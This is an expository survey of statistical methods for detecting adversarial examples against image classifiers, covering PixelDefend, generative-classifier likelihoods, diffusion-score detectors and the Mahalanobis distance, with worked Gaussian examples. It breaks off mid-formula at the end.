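# Stochastic Detection of Adversarial Examples by Likelihood and Distance Across Classifiers

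## What likelihood and distance mean for a possibly attacked input

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows two pictures of a bagel that look identical, but a neural network labels one of them a piano. Researchers knew of similar attacks on simple spam filters by 2004, according to NIST (2025), the United States standards institute. The subject grew after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to mislead neural networks.

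One defense against altered inputs is to rebuild the classifier so that it labels them correctly. Another is to leave the classifier unchanged and put a detector in front of it that rejects suspicious inputs. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) treat these as separate goals in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. Theoretical results link building a detector that no attacker can beat to building a classifier that no attacker can beat, so detection may be harder than it sounds.

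One family of detectors measures how probable an input is under a model of clean data, or how far it lies from a clean reference. Data is clean if nobody has altered it to mislead the classifier. Many of these detectors also use random noise or randomly drawn networks. The family has no standard algorithm, and its members make quite different assumptions. Some older ones are still used for comparison. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) lists two existing methods: the Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance from clean data, and local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates how many dimensions the data around an input fill.

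### What the attacker may change and what the attacker knows

The clean example is $x^*$, and the received input is $x = x^* + \Delta x$. The perturbation distance is the size of $\Delta x$. In the L2 norm, this is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In the L-infinity norm, it is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest distance the attacker may use.

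The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image consists of 3,072 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. Changing one number from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 in both norms. Shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an L-infinity distance of only 0.03 but an L2 distance of 1.74. An attacker limited to a small L-infinity distance can therefore still change every number in the image slightly.

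*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) used that budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 because it was the smallest at which almost every attack succeeded. One of the paper's networks correctly labelled 93.8% of clean test images but only 3.91% of attacked ones. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, a budget of 2/255 was enough.

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, the logit $z_i$, and picks the class with the highest. The softmax formula, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. Li and colleagues caution that these numbers are very often not probabilities, although people call them that. A network isn't guaranteed to be right 99 times in 100 when its softmax score is 0.99. The predicted label changes at the decision boundary, which is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest logit. Each logit is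 usually a weighted sum of the activations in the next-to-last layer. Those activations make up the feature space, and many detectors take their measurements there instead of on the pixels.

A detector may face an oblivious attacker, who targets the classifier without knowing that a detector exists, or an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and tries to mislead both it and the classifier. Eniser, Christakis and Wüstholz (2020), in *RAID*, call the oblivious attacker "static", and Aldahdooh and colleagues use "zero knowledge" and "perfect knowledge" for the two cases. The common terms "white-box" and "black-box" are worse because papers define them differently, so a claim that a detector withstands black-box attacks is ambiguous. For Aldahdooh and colleagues, a black-box attacker cannot look inside the classifier, whereas in *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) a black-box attacker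 has full access to the classifier but knows nothing of the detector.

The main concern is an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around the defence. NIST notes that defences have repeatedly looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows the defence completely, with a narrow exception for secrets that the defender can easily replace. Random numbers drawn anew for each input fall under this exception, which is one reason to use randomness in a detector.

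### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags those whose score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that it flags, and Aldahdooh and colleagues count only those that fooled the classifier. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.880 to 0.982 for one detector across four attacks on the same CIFAR-10 classifier.

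These are good numbers, but an AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Suppose one input in a thousand is adversarial, and a detector catches 99% of those at a false positive rate of 1%. It flags about eleven of every thousand inputs, and ten of those are clean. Whether a detector is usable depends on how it performs at very low false positive rates, which the AUROC barely reflects.

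Detection results also depend on which inputs count as clean. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, counted both ordinary images and images with added random noise as non-adversarial. They reached an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This test is harder and fairer than one with only noise-free images, because a detector that reacts to any corruption would do badly on it.

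### Two measurements and a missing original

Likelihood is the probability density that a model of clean data assigns to an input. Density has no natural scale, so a single value is meaningful only in comparison with the values for known clean inputs. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) ranks the new input's density among those of the training images. If only one training image in a hundred has a density as low as the new input's, the input gets a p-value of about 0.01. Flagging inputs with p-values of 0.01 or less gives a false positive rate of about 1%, provided that future clean inputs resemble the training images.

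At test time the detector has only $x$, so it cannot measure the obvious distance, the one between $x$ and the clean original $x^*$. If it had both, comparing them would be enough to detect an attack.

For attacked CIFAR-10 images, Roth and colleagues divided the distance to the image's own original by the distance to the nearest other image in the data. The ratio averaged 0.075 for L-infinity attacks and 0.088 for L2 attacks. At 0.075, the nearest other image is about thirteen times as far away as the original, and by the triangle inequality the attack can have changed the distance to that other image by at most 7.5%. Ordinary variation among photographs probably hides a difference of that size. A detector does not have the original, so it needs a substitute for the distance to it, and the substitutes in use are quite different from one another.

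Stored clean data is the most common one, usually with distances in feature space. Small pixel changes can become large there: Roth and colleagues found that attacks displace the features much further than random noise of about the same size does. Feinman and colleagues take the predicted label $t$, collect the training examples $X_t$ with that label, and compute

$$\hat{K}(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2 / \sigma^2\right),$$

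where $\phi$ maps an input to its features and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the contribution of a training example fades with distance. This is a kernel density estimate, up to a constant factor, so it counts as a likelihood. It also contains nothing except distances. The line between the two measurements is thinner than their names suggest, and *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) treats both as ways to express one idea, the novelty of an input relative to the training data.

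The distance to the decision boundary is how far $x$ would have to move before its label changes, and measuring it requires no stored data. Roth and colleagues found that attacked images were farther from the boundary than clean ones, with average L2 distances of 0.37 and 0.27 respectively, even though attackers try to keep their changes small. However, their attack continued after the label had changed. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes would presumably leave its images much closer to the boundary.

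A denoised copy is the most direct replacement for $x^*$. *MagNet* (2017) rebuilds the input with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild clean images, and uses the gap between the input and its rebuilt version to estimate the distance to clean data. The threshold comes from held-out clean images, as *Security Matters* (2018) explains. This detector is more likely to miss attacked inputs with a small rebuilding error. Song and colleagues instead look for a more probable image within a small L-infinity distance of the input and classify that image. Both methods rely on the copy being near the true original, which can't be checked in deployment.

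### Where the randomness comes in

The word "stochastic" covers several unrelated practices. Roth and colleagues run one fixed network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and record how the gaps between the logits shift. Feinman and colleagues run the unchanged input through 50 random versions of one classifier, each with some hidden units switched off (a technique called dropout), and compute the variance of the predictions. Theirs is an uncertainty-based detector, which flags inputs on which the prediction is spread out or varies between sampled models. Mutual information is another score of this type. A fitted probability model, such as the one Song and colleagues use, does not have to make random draws at test time. It is stochastic only in that it assumes clean images are drawn from some distribution.

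Randomness can also be used only to hide which detector will check an input, without measuring anything about it. For each input, *MagNet* picks one of several autoencoders at random. Eniser and colleagues train a pool of detectors on different sets of neurons, pick one at random for each input, and argue that no attacker could tailor an attack to the whole pool. But an adaptive attacker can still know how the detector is chosen and look for inputs that succeed on average across the pool.

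A score computed for each class depends on the predicted label. If an attack makes a classifier label a photograph of a cat as a dog, the image may be ordinary as a photograph but very strange as a dog. The density estimate in Feinman and colleagues can detect this mismatch because it compares the input only with training examples of the predicted class. A single model of all images, like the one in Song and colleagues, can miss it because it ignores the label.

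A score computed "for each classifier" uses the same input and class but a different network each time. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) compares the probabilities that the main classifier and a differently trained second network give to the main classifier's favoured class, and uses the difference as its score. Feature-space distances also depend on the classifier, even when it isn't mentioned. Each network has its own feature space, so the same image can be close to clean cat images in one and far from them in another.

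### Two Gaussian classes

A density score and an uncertainty score can disagree. Suppose, for example, that the inputs are points in a plane and that two equally common classes, A and B, are Gaussians with unit variance centred at (0, 0) and (4, 0). For a point with horizontal coordinate $x_1$, the log-odds in favour of B are $4x_1 - 8$. The decision boundary is therefore the vertical line $x_1 = 2$, and the classifier labels everything to the right of it as B.

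Let $r$ be a point's distance from B's centre. The tail probability, which is the share of class B examples at least this far out, is $\exp(-r^2/2)$. The density is the same expression divided by $2\pi$, so in this case ranking points from most to least likely gives the same order as ranking them from nearest to farthest.

| Input | Probability of class B | Distance from B's centre | Tail probability |
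|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 0) | 0.69 | 1.8 | 0.20 |
| (6, 5) | 0.9999999 | 5.4 | 0.0000005 |
| (4, 0) | 0.9997 | 0 | 1 |

The classifier labels all three points as B. An uncertainty score flags the point at (2.2, 0) because the classifier's probability of 0.69 for B is far from certain. The density score does not flag it, because one in five clean B examples lies at least as far from the centre of B. A density detector with a 5% false positive rate on class B would flag only points more than 2.45 from that centre.

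At (6, 5), by contrast, clean examples of either class almost never appear, yet the classifier is even more confident than at the centre of B. Its log-odds depend only on how far right the point lies, so they keep growing in that direction whether or not there is any data nearby.

At (4, 0), neither score flags the input, and a better score of the same kind would not help. If an attacker could move a class A example there, it would coincide with a typical B. In this plane, a typical A would have to move about 4 units, which is a large change. A deep network offers less protection, because a faint change to the pixels can move an input far in feature space.

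### The assumptions to test

Whether any of these detectors works depends on where attacked inputs actually end up, and each detector builds in a guess about that.

Adversarial inputs may be improbable under the distribution of the training data. Song and colleagues state this as a hypothesis, and *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a formal argument that adversarial examples diverge statistically from clean training points. But an improbable input is not necessarily an attack, since Song and colleagues found that random noise also pushes images out of the training distribution, without reducing accuracy as much.

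Another guess is that adversarial inputs lie at an unusual distance from clean data or from the classifier's decision boundary. Feinman and colleagues assume that these inputs fall off the data manifold, the thin surface in the space of all possible images where natural images are thought to lie. They acknowledge that an adversarial input can also lie close to clean examples of the wrong class and far from the boundary, where density and uncertainty are of little help in detecting it.

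Noise-based detectors assume that adversarial inputs react unusually to noise. Roth and colleagues conjecture that common attacks overfit to the exact input, so noise partly undoes them and pulls the logits back towards the true class. This requires the log-odds to be nonlinear around an attacked input. In the two-Gaussian example they are linear, so noise shifts them by zero on average everywhere and the test would not detect attacks. An earlier detector instead adds noise to the network's weights, assuming that small random changes flip the label of an adversarial input more often than that of a normal input. Eniser and colleagues tested this assumption and report that it does not hold in general, pointing to inputs that the network mislabels with high confidence.

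Detectors that compare networks assume that an adversarial input will not fool a second classifier. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe one based on the hypothesis that different models make different mistakes on the same attacked input. Song and colleagues start from nearly the opposite observation, that an image built to fool one network often fools others too.

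## Scoring an input by its likelihood under a generative model

Attacks on one network carry over to others, so the fault is unlikely to lie in the quirks of a single network. Song and colleagues therefore looked for a property of adversarial images that does not depend on the classifier, and chose their low probability under the distribution of clean images. The networks all learned from the same training images, hardly any of which resemble the attacked ones, so all of them are liable to misclassify attacked images. If that is right, a defender can detect an attack using only a model of clean data, without knowing the classifier or the attack method.

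### Ranking an image with PixelCNN

The model that Song and colleagues chose is PixelCNN, a neural network that computes the probability of an image one number at a time. It goes through the image row by row. At each position it gives a probability to each of the 256 possible values, based on all the numbers it has already passed. The chain rule of probability turns these into the probability of the whole image:

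$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{3072} p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

The chain rule is exact, so any error in the likelihood comes from the network's predictions at each step. A pixel in the middle of a blue sky is easy to predict from its neighbours. If an attacker shifts it slightly, its new value is less probable, and later pixels become harder to predict because their context has changed. Each drop in probability is tiny, but the drops can add up across the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

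Likelihood is usually reported in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. A lower score means the image is more probable under the model. Clean CIFAR-10 test images average about 3.0, while a uniform distribution over pixel values would give 8.

To turn this into a test, let $T$ be the number of training images that are no more probable than the input. With $N$ training images, the p-value is

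$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}.$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an input less probable than all of them gets a p-value of 1/50,001. The formula is exact if a new clean image is interchangeable with the training images. That isn't guaranteed, because PixelCNN was trained on those images and may assign them too high a likelihood. Song and colleagues computed p-values for clean test images and found them spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected if the formula is accurate.

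They then used a budget of 8/255 to attack a classifier that labels 92% of clean test images correctly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes the image in a single step, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) search for the smallest change that flips the label. The last column of the table covers PixelDefend itself, which shifts the image slightly towards more probable values before passing it to the classifier. Song and colleagues published the detection results as curves, so the table describes them in words.

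| Change to the image | Classifier accuracy | Detection by p-value | Accuracy after PixelDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | | 85% |
| Random noise | 87% | Strong | 83% |
| FGSM | 15% | Strong | 46% |
| BIM | 0% | Strong | 46% |
| DeepFool | 6% | Weaker | 80% |
| CW | 0% | Weaker | 78% |

The random noise results are a problem for the method. Flagging every image above 4.5 bits per dimension would reject 9,874 of the 10,000 noisy test images (98.7%) and 175 of the clean ones, a false positive rate of 1.75%. But the classifier labels 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, so most of the noisy images rejected would be ones it classifies correctly.

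Song and colleagues answer this by defining a second classifier that copies the original on images scoring below 4.5 bits and guesses at random on those above. By their estimate, it would get 90.6% of clean test images right but only 11.0% of the noisy ones. The two classifiers are hard to tell apart on clean data, so a cautious defender should not count on success on noisy images, which certain networks just happen to achieve. In practice, that caution is a drawback wherever cameras and compression add noise to legitimate images.

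DeepFool and CW attacks were the hardest to detect but the easiest to undo, presumably because they make such small changes. For FGSM and BIM, more than half of the images kept a wrong label even after PixelDefend had moved them towards higher probability. Song and colleagues remark that PixelCNN is sensitive only to changes that make an image less probable, so the p-value is unlikely to reveal an attack that makes the image more probable.

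They also tried to fool the purifier and the classifier together. About ten hours of computing produced 100 images, none of which worked. They explained this partly by the depth of the computation, which makes the gradients, the derivatives that most attacks follow, vanish. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, later reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier behind PixelDefend to 9% at about the same budget of 8/255. Adversarial examples therefore did exist, and the first attack had missed them because its gradients were useless.

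### Classifying with the likelihoods themselves

PixelCNN takes no account of the label. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, bring it in by letting the generative model do the classifying. Their model estimates $p(x \mid y_c)$, how probable the image is among images of class $c$, and Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into a prediction:

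$$p(y_c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y_c)\,p(y_c)}{\sum_j p(x \mid y_j)\,p(y_j)}.$$

This is the softmax formula with the logit replaced by $\log p(x, y_c)$, the log of the joint probability of image and label. The size of a logit has no clear meaning in an ordinary network, but the size of this term measures how likely the model is to produce this image together with this label. The defender can therefore check whether the winning class's score is reasonably high in itself or only higher than the other classes' scores.

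In the two-Gaussian example, the point at (6, 5) has a log joint of −33.0 for class A and −17.0 for class B. Softmax uses only the gap of 16 between these logits, so it gives B a probability of 0.9999999 and discards the absolute values needed to reject the point. Clean B examples have an average log joint of −3.5 with a standard deviation of 1, which puts this point 13.5 standard deviations below the average.

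For images, Li and colleagues assume that a hidden vector $z$ of 64 or 128 numbers helps to generate each picture. The exact likelihood would require an integral over every possible $z$. They estimate it from ten random draws, using a second network $q$ that proposes plausible values:

$$p(x, y_c) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(x, z_k, y_c)}{q(z_k \mid x, y_c)}, \qquad K = 10.$$

They propose three detection rules, each with a threshold $\alpha$ standard deviations above the clean average:

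- Marginal detection flags an input if $-\log p(x)$ is too high, whatever its label.
- Logit detection flags it if $-\log p(x, y)$ is too high for the predicted label $y$, with a separate threshold for each class.
- Divergence detection compares the predicted class probabilities with the average for clean examples of that class. It flags predictions that are unusually unsure or, with some measures of divergence, unusually sure.

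Marginal and logit detection use similar scores. The marginal probability is the sum of the joint probabilities over all classes, and a generative classifier picks the class with the largest joint probability. With ten classes, the log of the sum exceeds the log of the largest term by at most $\log 10$, or about 2.3, which is small for an image with thousands of values. The label helps because the joint probabilities also determine the predicted class. To get a cat image classified as a dog, an attacker must make its joint probability with the label "dog" at least as high as with "cat". Under an accurate model, the resulting image either is improbable with both labels, so the likelihood rules reject it, or really does look like both animals.

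The experiments show how much detection depends on an accurate generative model. Li and colleagues set the thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on clean training data and used an attacker who had full access to the classifier but did not know about the detector. On MNIST, the detectors caught attacks at L-infinity budgets of 0.3 and above, where the digits are already visibly damaged. Results were worse on natural images. The fully generative models labelled fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the main tests used only airplanes and frogs. Even on these two classes, marginal and logit detection missed attacks with a budget of 0.1, about three times 8/255, although these attacks often succeeded and left visible marks.

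Divergence detection did better against CW, with detection rates above 95% on MNIST. CW leaves the top two classes almost tied, which is what that rule detects.

Li and colleagues suspect that their likelihood, which is based on per-pixel squared error, suits photographs poorly. When they modelled the features of an existing CIFAR-10 network instead of the pixels, accuracy on all ten classes rose to about 90% and logit detection worked much better. But this gives up part of the original idea, because the features now come from an ordinary network and an attack can change them.

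Li and colleagues also tested whether their defence was only hiding its gradients, as PixelDefend had. If it were, an attack without access to the gradients should do better than one with it, but it did worse. At a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, their best model kept 29.7% accuracy against an attack with exact gradients and 79.0% against one that estimated them from the outputs. In a further test, an adaptive attacker could lower the detection rate only by fooling the classifier less often, and they concluded that this attacker could not beat the classifier and the detector together. Their evidence was better than that in most papers of the time, but Tramèr and colleagues (2020) still circumvented the defence when they tested thirteen published defences with adaptive attacks.

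### Averaging the gradient of the log density

A more recent detector leaves the likelihood aside and measures how steeply it changes. In statistics, the score of an input is the gradient of the log density,

$$s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x).$$

The gradient of the log-density is a vector with one component for every number in the image, and it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, it equals $-(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Its length is the distance from $x$ to the mean divided by the variance, so here again the likelihood measurement is also a measurement of distance.

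Diffusion models estimate such scores to generate images. They start from pure noise and remove it gradually, using scores they have learned for noisy data at each of many noise levels, here 1,000. Yoon and colleagues (2021) observed that clean images usually have shorter scores than attacked ones at the same noise level. But the ranges overlap, and how well the scores separate the two groups depends heavily on the level. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, measured an AUROC of 0.48 at level 1, 0.88 at level 20 and 0.60 at level 100 on ImageNet with one of their attacks.

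Their remedy is to add noise to the input at many levels and average the scores. The expected perturbation score, or EPS, is

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,T)}\left[\nabla \log p_t(x_t)\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the input with noise of level $t$ and $p_t$ is the density of clean data with the same noise. They use levels up to 20 on CIFAR-10 and up to 50 on ImageNet.

The full detector, EPS-AD, compares $S(x)$ with the same quantity for a set of clean images through a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. For a single input, two of its three terms are the same whatever the input is. What remains is the average similarity

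$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} k\big(S(x_i), S(x)\big),$$

where the kernel $k$ is close to 1 for similar arrows and close to 0 for very different ones. This is again a kernel density estimate, moved from feature space to the space of scores. Part of the kernel is a neural network, which Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 clean images and 20,000 FGSM images with a budget of 1/255. The detector has therefore seen attacks, though only simple ones.

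Their results for ImageNet under projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterated attack much like BIM, show what each ingredient contributes:

| What the detector measures | AUROC at 4/255 | AUROC at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density in feature space | 0.972 | 0.817 |
| Mahalanobis distance in feature space | 0.977 | 0.812 |
| Length of the score at one noise level | 0.897 | 0.535 |
| Length of the averaged score | 0.998 | 0.615 |
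| Averaged score with trained kernel (EPS-AD) | 1.000 | 0.964 |

Averaging the scores is nearly enough for detection at 4/255, but at 1/255 the length of the averaged score is a poor detector, and most of the performance comes from the trained kernel. The kernel also depends on the scores, since it reached only about 0.71 on raw images.

It is less clear why averaging helps than the paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues prove that if clean data are Gaussian, a perturbation $\varepsilon$ shifts the score at level $t$ by $\varepsilon / v_t$, where $v_t$ is the variance of the noisy data. The scores of clean images have a spread of $1/\sqrt{v_t}$. Dividing the shift by the spread gives $\varepsilon/\sqrt{v_t}$, which is largest when there is least noise, so the lowest levels should work best. But in the CIFAR-10 experiments, a range that stopped at level 1 gave an AUROC of 0.52, barely better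 than guessing, while a range up to level 20 gave 0.999.

Noisy copies can never hold more information about the input than the input itself does, so the proof also cannot show that they do. A likelier explanation is that a network's estimate of the score is unreliable at any single noise level, especially the lowest, and that averaging cancels some of the errors. This explanation fits one of Zhang and colleagues' own tests, in which leaving out the noise lowered the AUROC at 1/255 by only 1.9 points on average across twelve attacks.

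*Detecting Adversarial Data using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested EPS-AD against its own detector and others. On a subset of ImageNet, EPS-AD had an AUROC above 0.99 for all eight gradient-based attacks, but it took 397 seconds per 100 images, while the other detectors took 2 to 5. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) applies the averaged score outside detection, using its length in a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model. A variant that used the score from a single noise level instead of the average raised the accuracy of two existing purifiers on clean images but did not help them against an adaptive attack. Accuracy under attack fell from 36.7% to 34.2% for one purifier and from 48.0% to 47.2% for the other, though the second drop is within the variation between runs.

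None of these AUROCs were measured against an attacker who knew about the detector. Both detection papers call some of their attacks "adaptive", but those attacks adapt only to the classifier. Zhang and colleagues ran one test with an attack that also adapted to the detector, on CIFAR-10 at 4/255. A parameter $\alpha$ set how much weight the attack gave to evading EPS-AD. At $\alpha = 0$ the attack fooled the classifier 96% of the time and the AUROC was 1.00. At $\alpha = 1$ the AUROC fell to 0.915, but the attack fooled the classifier only 4% of the time.

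The authors interpret this as robustness, and the trade-off may well be real, but the test is still weak evidence. At $\alpha = 1$ the AUROC mostly describes failed attacks, which nobody needs to detect. An attacker would choose an intermediate weight, and the AUROC had already fallen to 0.935 at $\alpha = 0.00001$. The paper does not report how often the classifier was wrong at that setting, or how many images fooled both the classifier and the detector, which is the number a defender needs. The iterated attacks also ran for five steps by default, which is very few for judging a defence.

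### High density and typical data

All of these methods treat a high likelihood as a sign of clean data. However, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reports that generative models trained only on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. A one-sided test that rejects only low likelihoods would have accepted the house numbers more readily than the clean test images.

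This can happen with a Gaussian, for example one with 3,072 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the centre, where the log density is about 1,536 higher than at an ordinary sample, but almost no samples fall near it. Their distance from the centre is about 55.4, the square root of 3,072, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. Points drawn from a narrower Gaussian with the same centre and standard deviation 0.5 are all about 28 from the centre, where the original distribution almost never produces samples. Yet their log density under the original model is about 1,150 higher than that of the model's own samples.

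Nalisnick and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the house-number images, whose pixel values have about the same average as CIFAR-10's but vary less. Smooth images are easy to predict pixel by pixel, regardless of what they show.

An input is typical if its log density is close to the average for clean data, so a typicality test flags inputs that are too probable as well as those that are too improbable. Li and colleagues mention adding a second threshold to their own detectors for this purpose, but leave it for future work. Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) dispute the typicality explanation. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, they argue that the models estimate the density badly, and that a better model would correctly give house numbers a low density.

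The second threshold removes one weakness in detecting adversarial examples but leaves a larger one, because a vast range of images share any given log density. In the Gaussian example, rotating a point about the centre changes its coordinates without changing its density. An attacker therefore doesn't need to match the clean image, only to produce an image whose log density falls in the normal range.

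These detectors may not respond to what is unusual for the dataset in question. Zhang and colleagues replaced their CIFAR-10 diffusion model with one trained on ImageNet and still used it to detect attacks on CIFAR-10 images. At a budget of 2/255, the AUROCs ranged from 0.966 to 0.999, about as high as before. A detector that depended on knowing what CIFAR-10 images look like would be unlikely to do so well with a model trained on other photographs. It probably reacts instead to fine-grained noise that would be unusual in any photograph. PixelCNN also reacts strongly to harmless random noise, which supports this explanation.

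### Whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold

A thin data manifold would explain why a density model can detect such faint noise. Suppose that clean data vary with a standard deviation of 1 in some directions (wide) and 0.01 in others (thin). For an input at the centre, a change of 0.03 in a thin direction lowers the log density by 4.5, while the same change in a wide direction lowers it by only 0.00045. A likelihood detector is therefore very sensitive to changes that move an input off the manifold and nearly insensitive to changes along it. The dispute is over which kind of change an attack must make.

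In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used synthetic data whose distribution is known exactly. The two classes are the surfaces of concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. They trained a network that made no mistakes on millions of random test points, then searched the spheres and found misclassified points close to correctly classified ones. These adversarial examples lie exactly on the data manifold and have the same density as every other point, so no likelihood test could single them out.

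They also proved that this is hard to avoid. In many dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any region that isn't extremely small. If a network errs on one point in a million of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about 0.21, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. This bound may not carry over to photographs, which do not lie on a sphere. It is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions, and the surface of natural images may have far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, so the nearest error on that surface could be much farther away.

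In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) used generative models to approximate the manifold of real images, including handwritten characters and clothing. Ordinary attacks, which can change any pixel, tended to leave the manifold. But when Stutz et al. restricted the search to the manifold, they found adversarial examples there too.

They regard the examples on the manifold as ordinary mistakes, like those a classifier makes on clean test images, and more training data reduces them. On that view, letting them through isn't a failure of the likelihood detector, because they are plausible images that the classifier should have labelled correctly. That is a reasonable way for a researcher to divide the problem, but it is less reassuring to someone who relies on the detector, because an attacker can search for those mistakes.

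By 2024 attackers had tools that made such searches easier. Wang and colleagues tested EPS-AD on attacks that use a generative model to keep the altered image looking natural. The attacker knew nothing about the detector. On three attacks built with generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator, the AUROC was 0.97, 0.70 and 0.73. On two attacks built with diffusion models it was 0.47 and 0.15. An AUROC of 0.15 means that the detector scored the clean image as more suspicious than the attacked one in 85% of pairs. Wang and colleagues were proposing a rival detector, and some of the attacks in their paper have no fixed perturbation budget, so these numbers may overstate the problem for small changes. Still, the AUROC fell from above 0.99 to 0.15 without any special effort to evade the detector. The attack only had to use the same kind of model as the defence. Leaving the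 manifold seems to be typical of attacks that add unconstrained pixel noise, but the definition of an adversarial example doesn't require it.

Li and colleagues reply differently to Gilmer's spheres example. They attribute the weakness to using one model to classify and another to detect, because an image the detector accepts can still lie in a region where the classifier is wrong. If a single generative model does both, an input that passes logit detection lies near the manifold of its predicted class, so the label should be right unless the image is ambiguous. This argument holds to the extent that the model is accurate for each class, and such accuracy was still far off for photographs. The best generative classifier they cite for CIFAR-10, a PixelCNN conditioned on the label, classified 72.4% of clean test images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the ordinary network whose features they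 used.

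## Measuring distance to the clean examples of each class

Li and colleagues got their best results on photographs by modelling the features of an ordinary network instead of pixels. A year earlier, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) had built a detector on features alone, the Mahalanobis detector, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It fits a Gaussian to a trained classifier's features for each class and measures how far a new input's features lie from the nearest Gaussian. It doesn't require retraining the classifier or using an image generator.

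### One Gaussian for each class

Let $\phi(x)$ be the features of an input, a list of $q$ numbers. The detector first averages the features of the $N_c$ training images in each class $c$ to get the class mean $\mu_c$. It then computes one covariance matrix for all classes together,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i = c} \big(\phi(x_i) - \mu_c\big)\big(\phi(x_i) - \mu_c\big)^\top,$$

which records how widely the features vary around their class means and which of them vary together. For the 512 features of one of Lee and colleagues' networks, this matrix has 131,328 separate entries. Sharing it across the ten classes of CIFAR-10 gives ten times as many images from which to estimate them.

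The squared Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ is

$$d_c^2(x) = \big(\phi(x) - \mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\phi(x) - \mu_c\big).$$

The inverse covariance scales each displacement by the usual spread in its direction. Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and an independent feature has a standard deviation of 0.5. A displacement of 1 adds 0.25 to the squared distance along the first feature and 4 along the second, whereas it would add 1 to the squared Euclidean distance in either case. The detector takes the smallest $d_c^2(x)$ over all classes and flags the input if that minimum is too large.

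This distance is also a likelihood. The log density of a Gaussian is

$$\log p(\phi(x) \mid c) = -\tfrac{1}{2} d_c^2(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma| - \tfrac{q}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The last two terms are the same for every input and, because the classes share $\Sigma$, for every class. Ranking inputs by their distance to the nearest class therefore gives the same order as ranking them by their highest density under any class. In the earlier two-Gaussian example, the squared distances are 3.24 for the point at (2.2, 0) and 29 for the point at (6, 5), so the second is far more suspicious by this measure, as it was by tail probability.

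All of this assumes that the features of each class really are Gaussian. Lee and colleagues argue for it from the form of the softmax. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, so the features of a softmax classifier "might also follow" such a distribution. But the implication runs in one direction only. Class densities of the form

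$$h(\phi)\, e^{w_c \cdot \phi + b_c}$$

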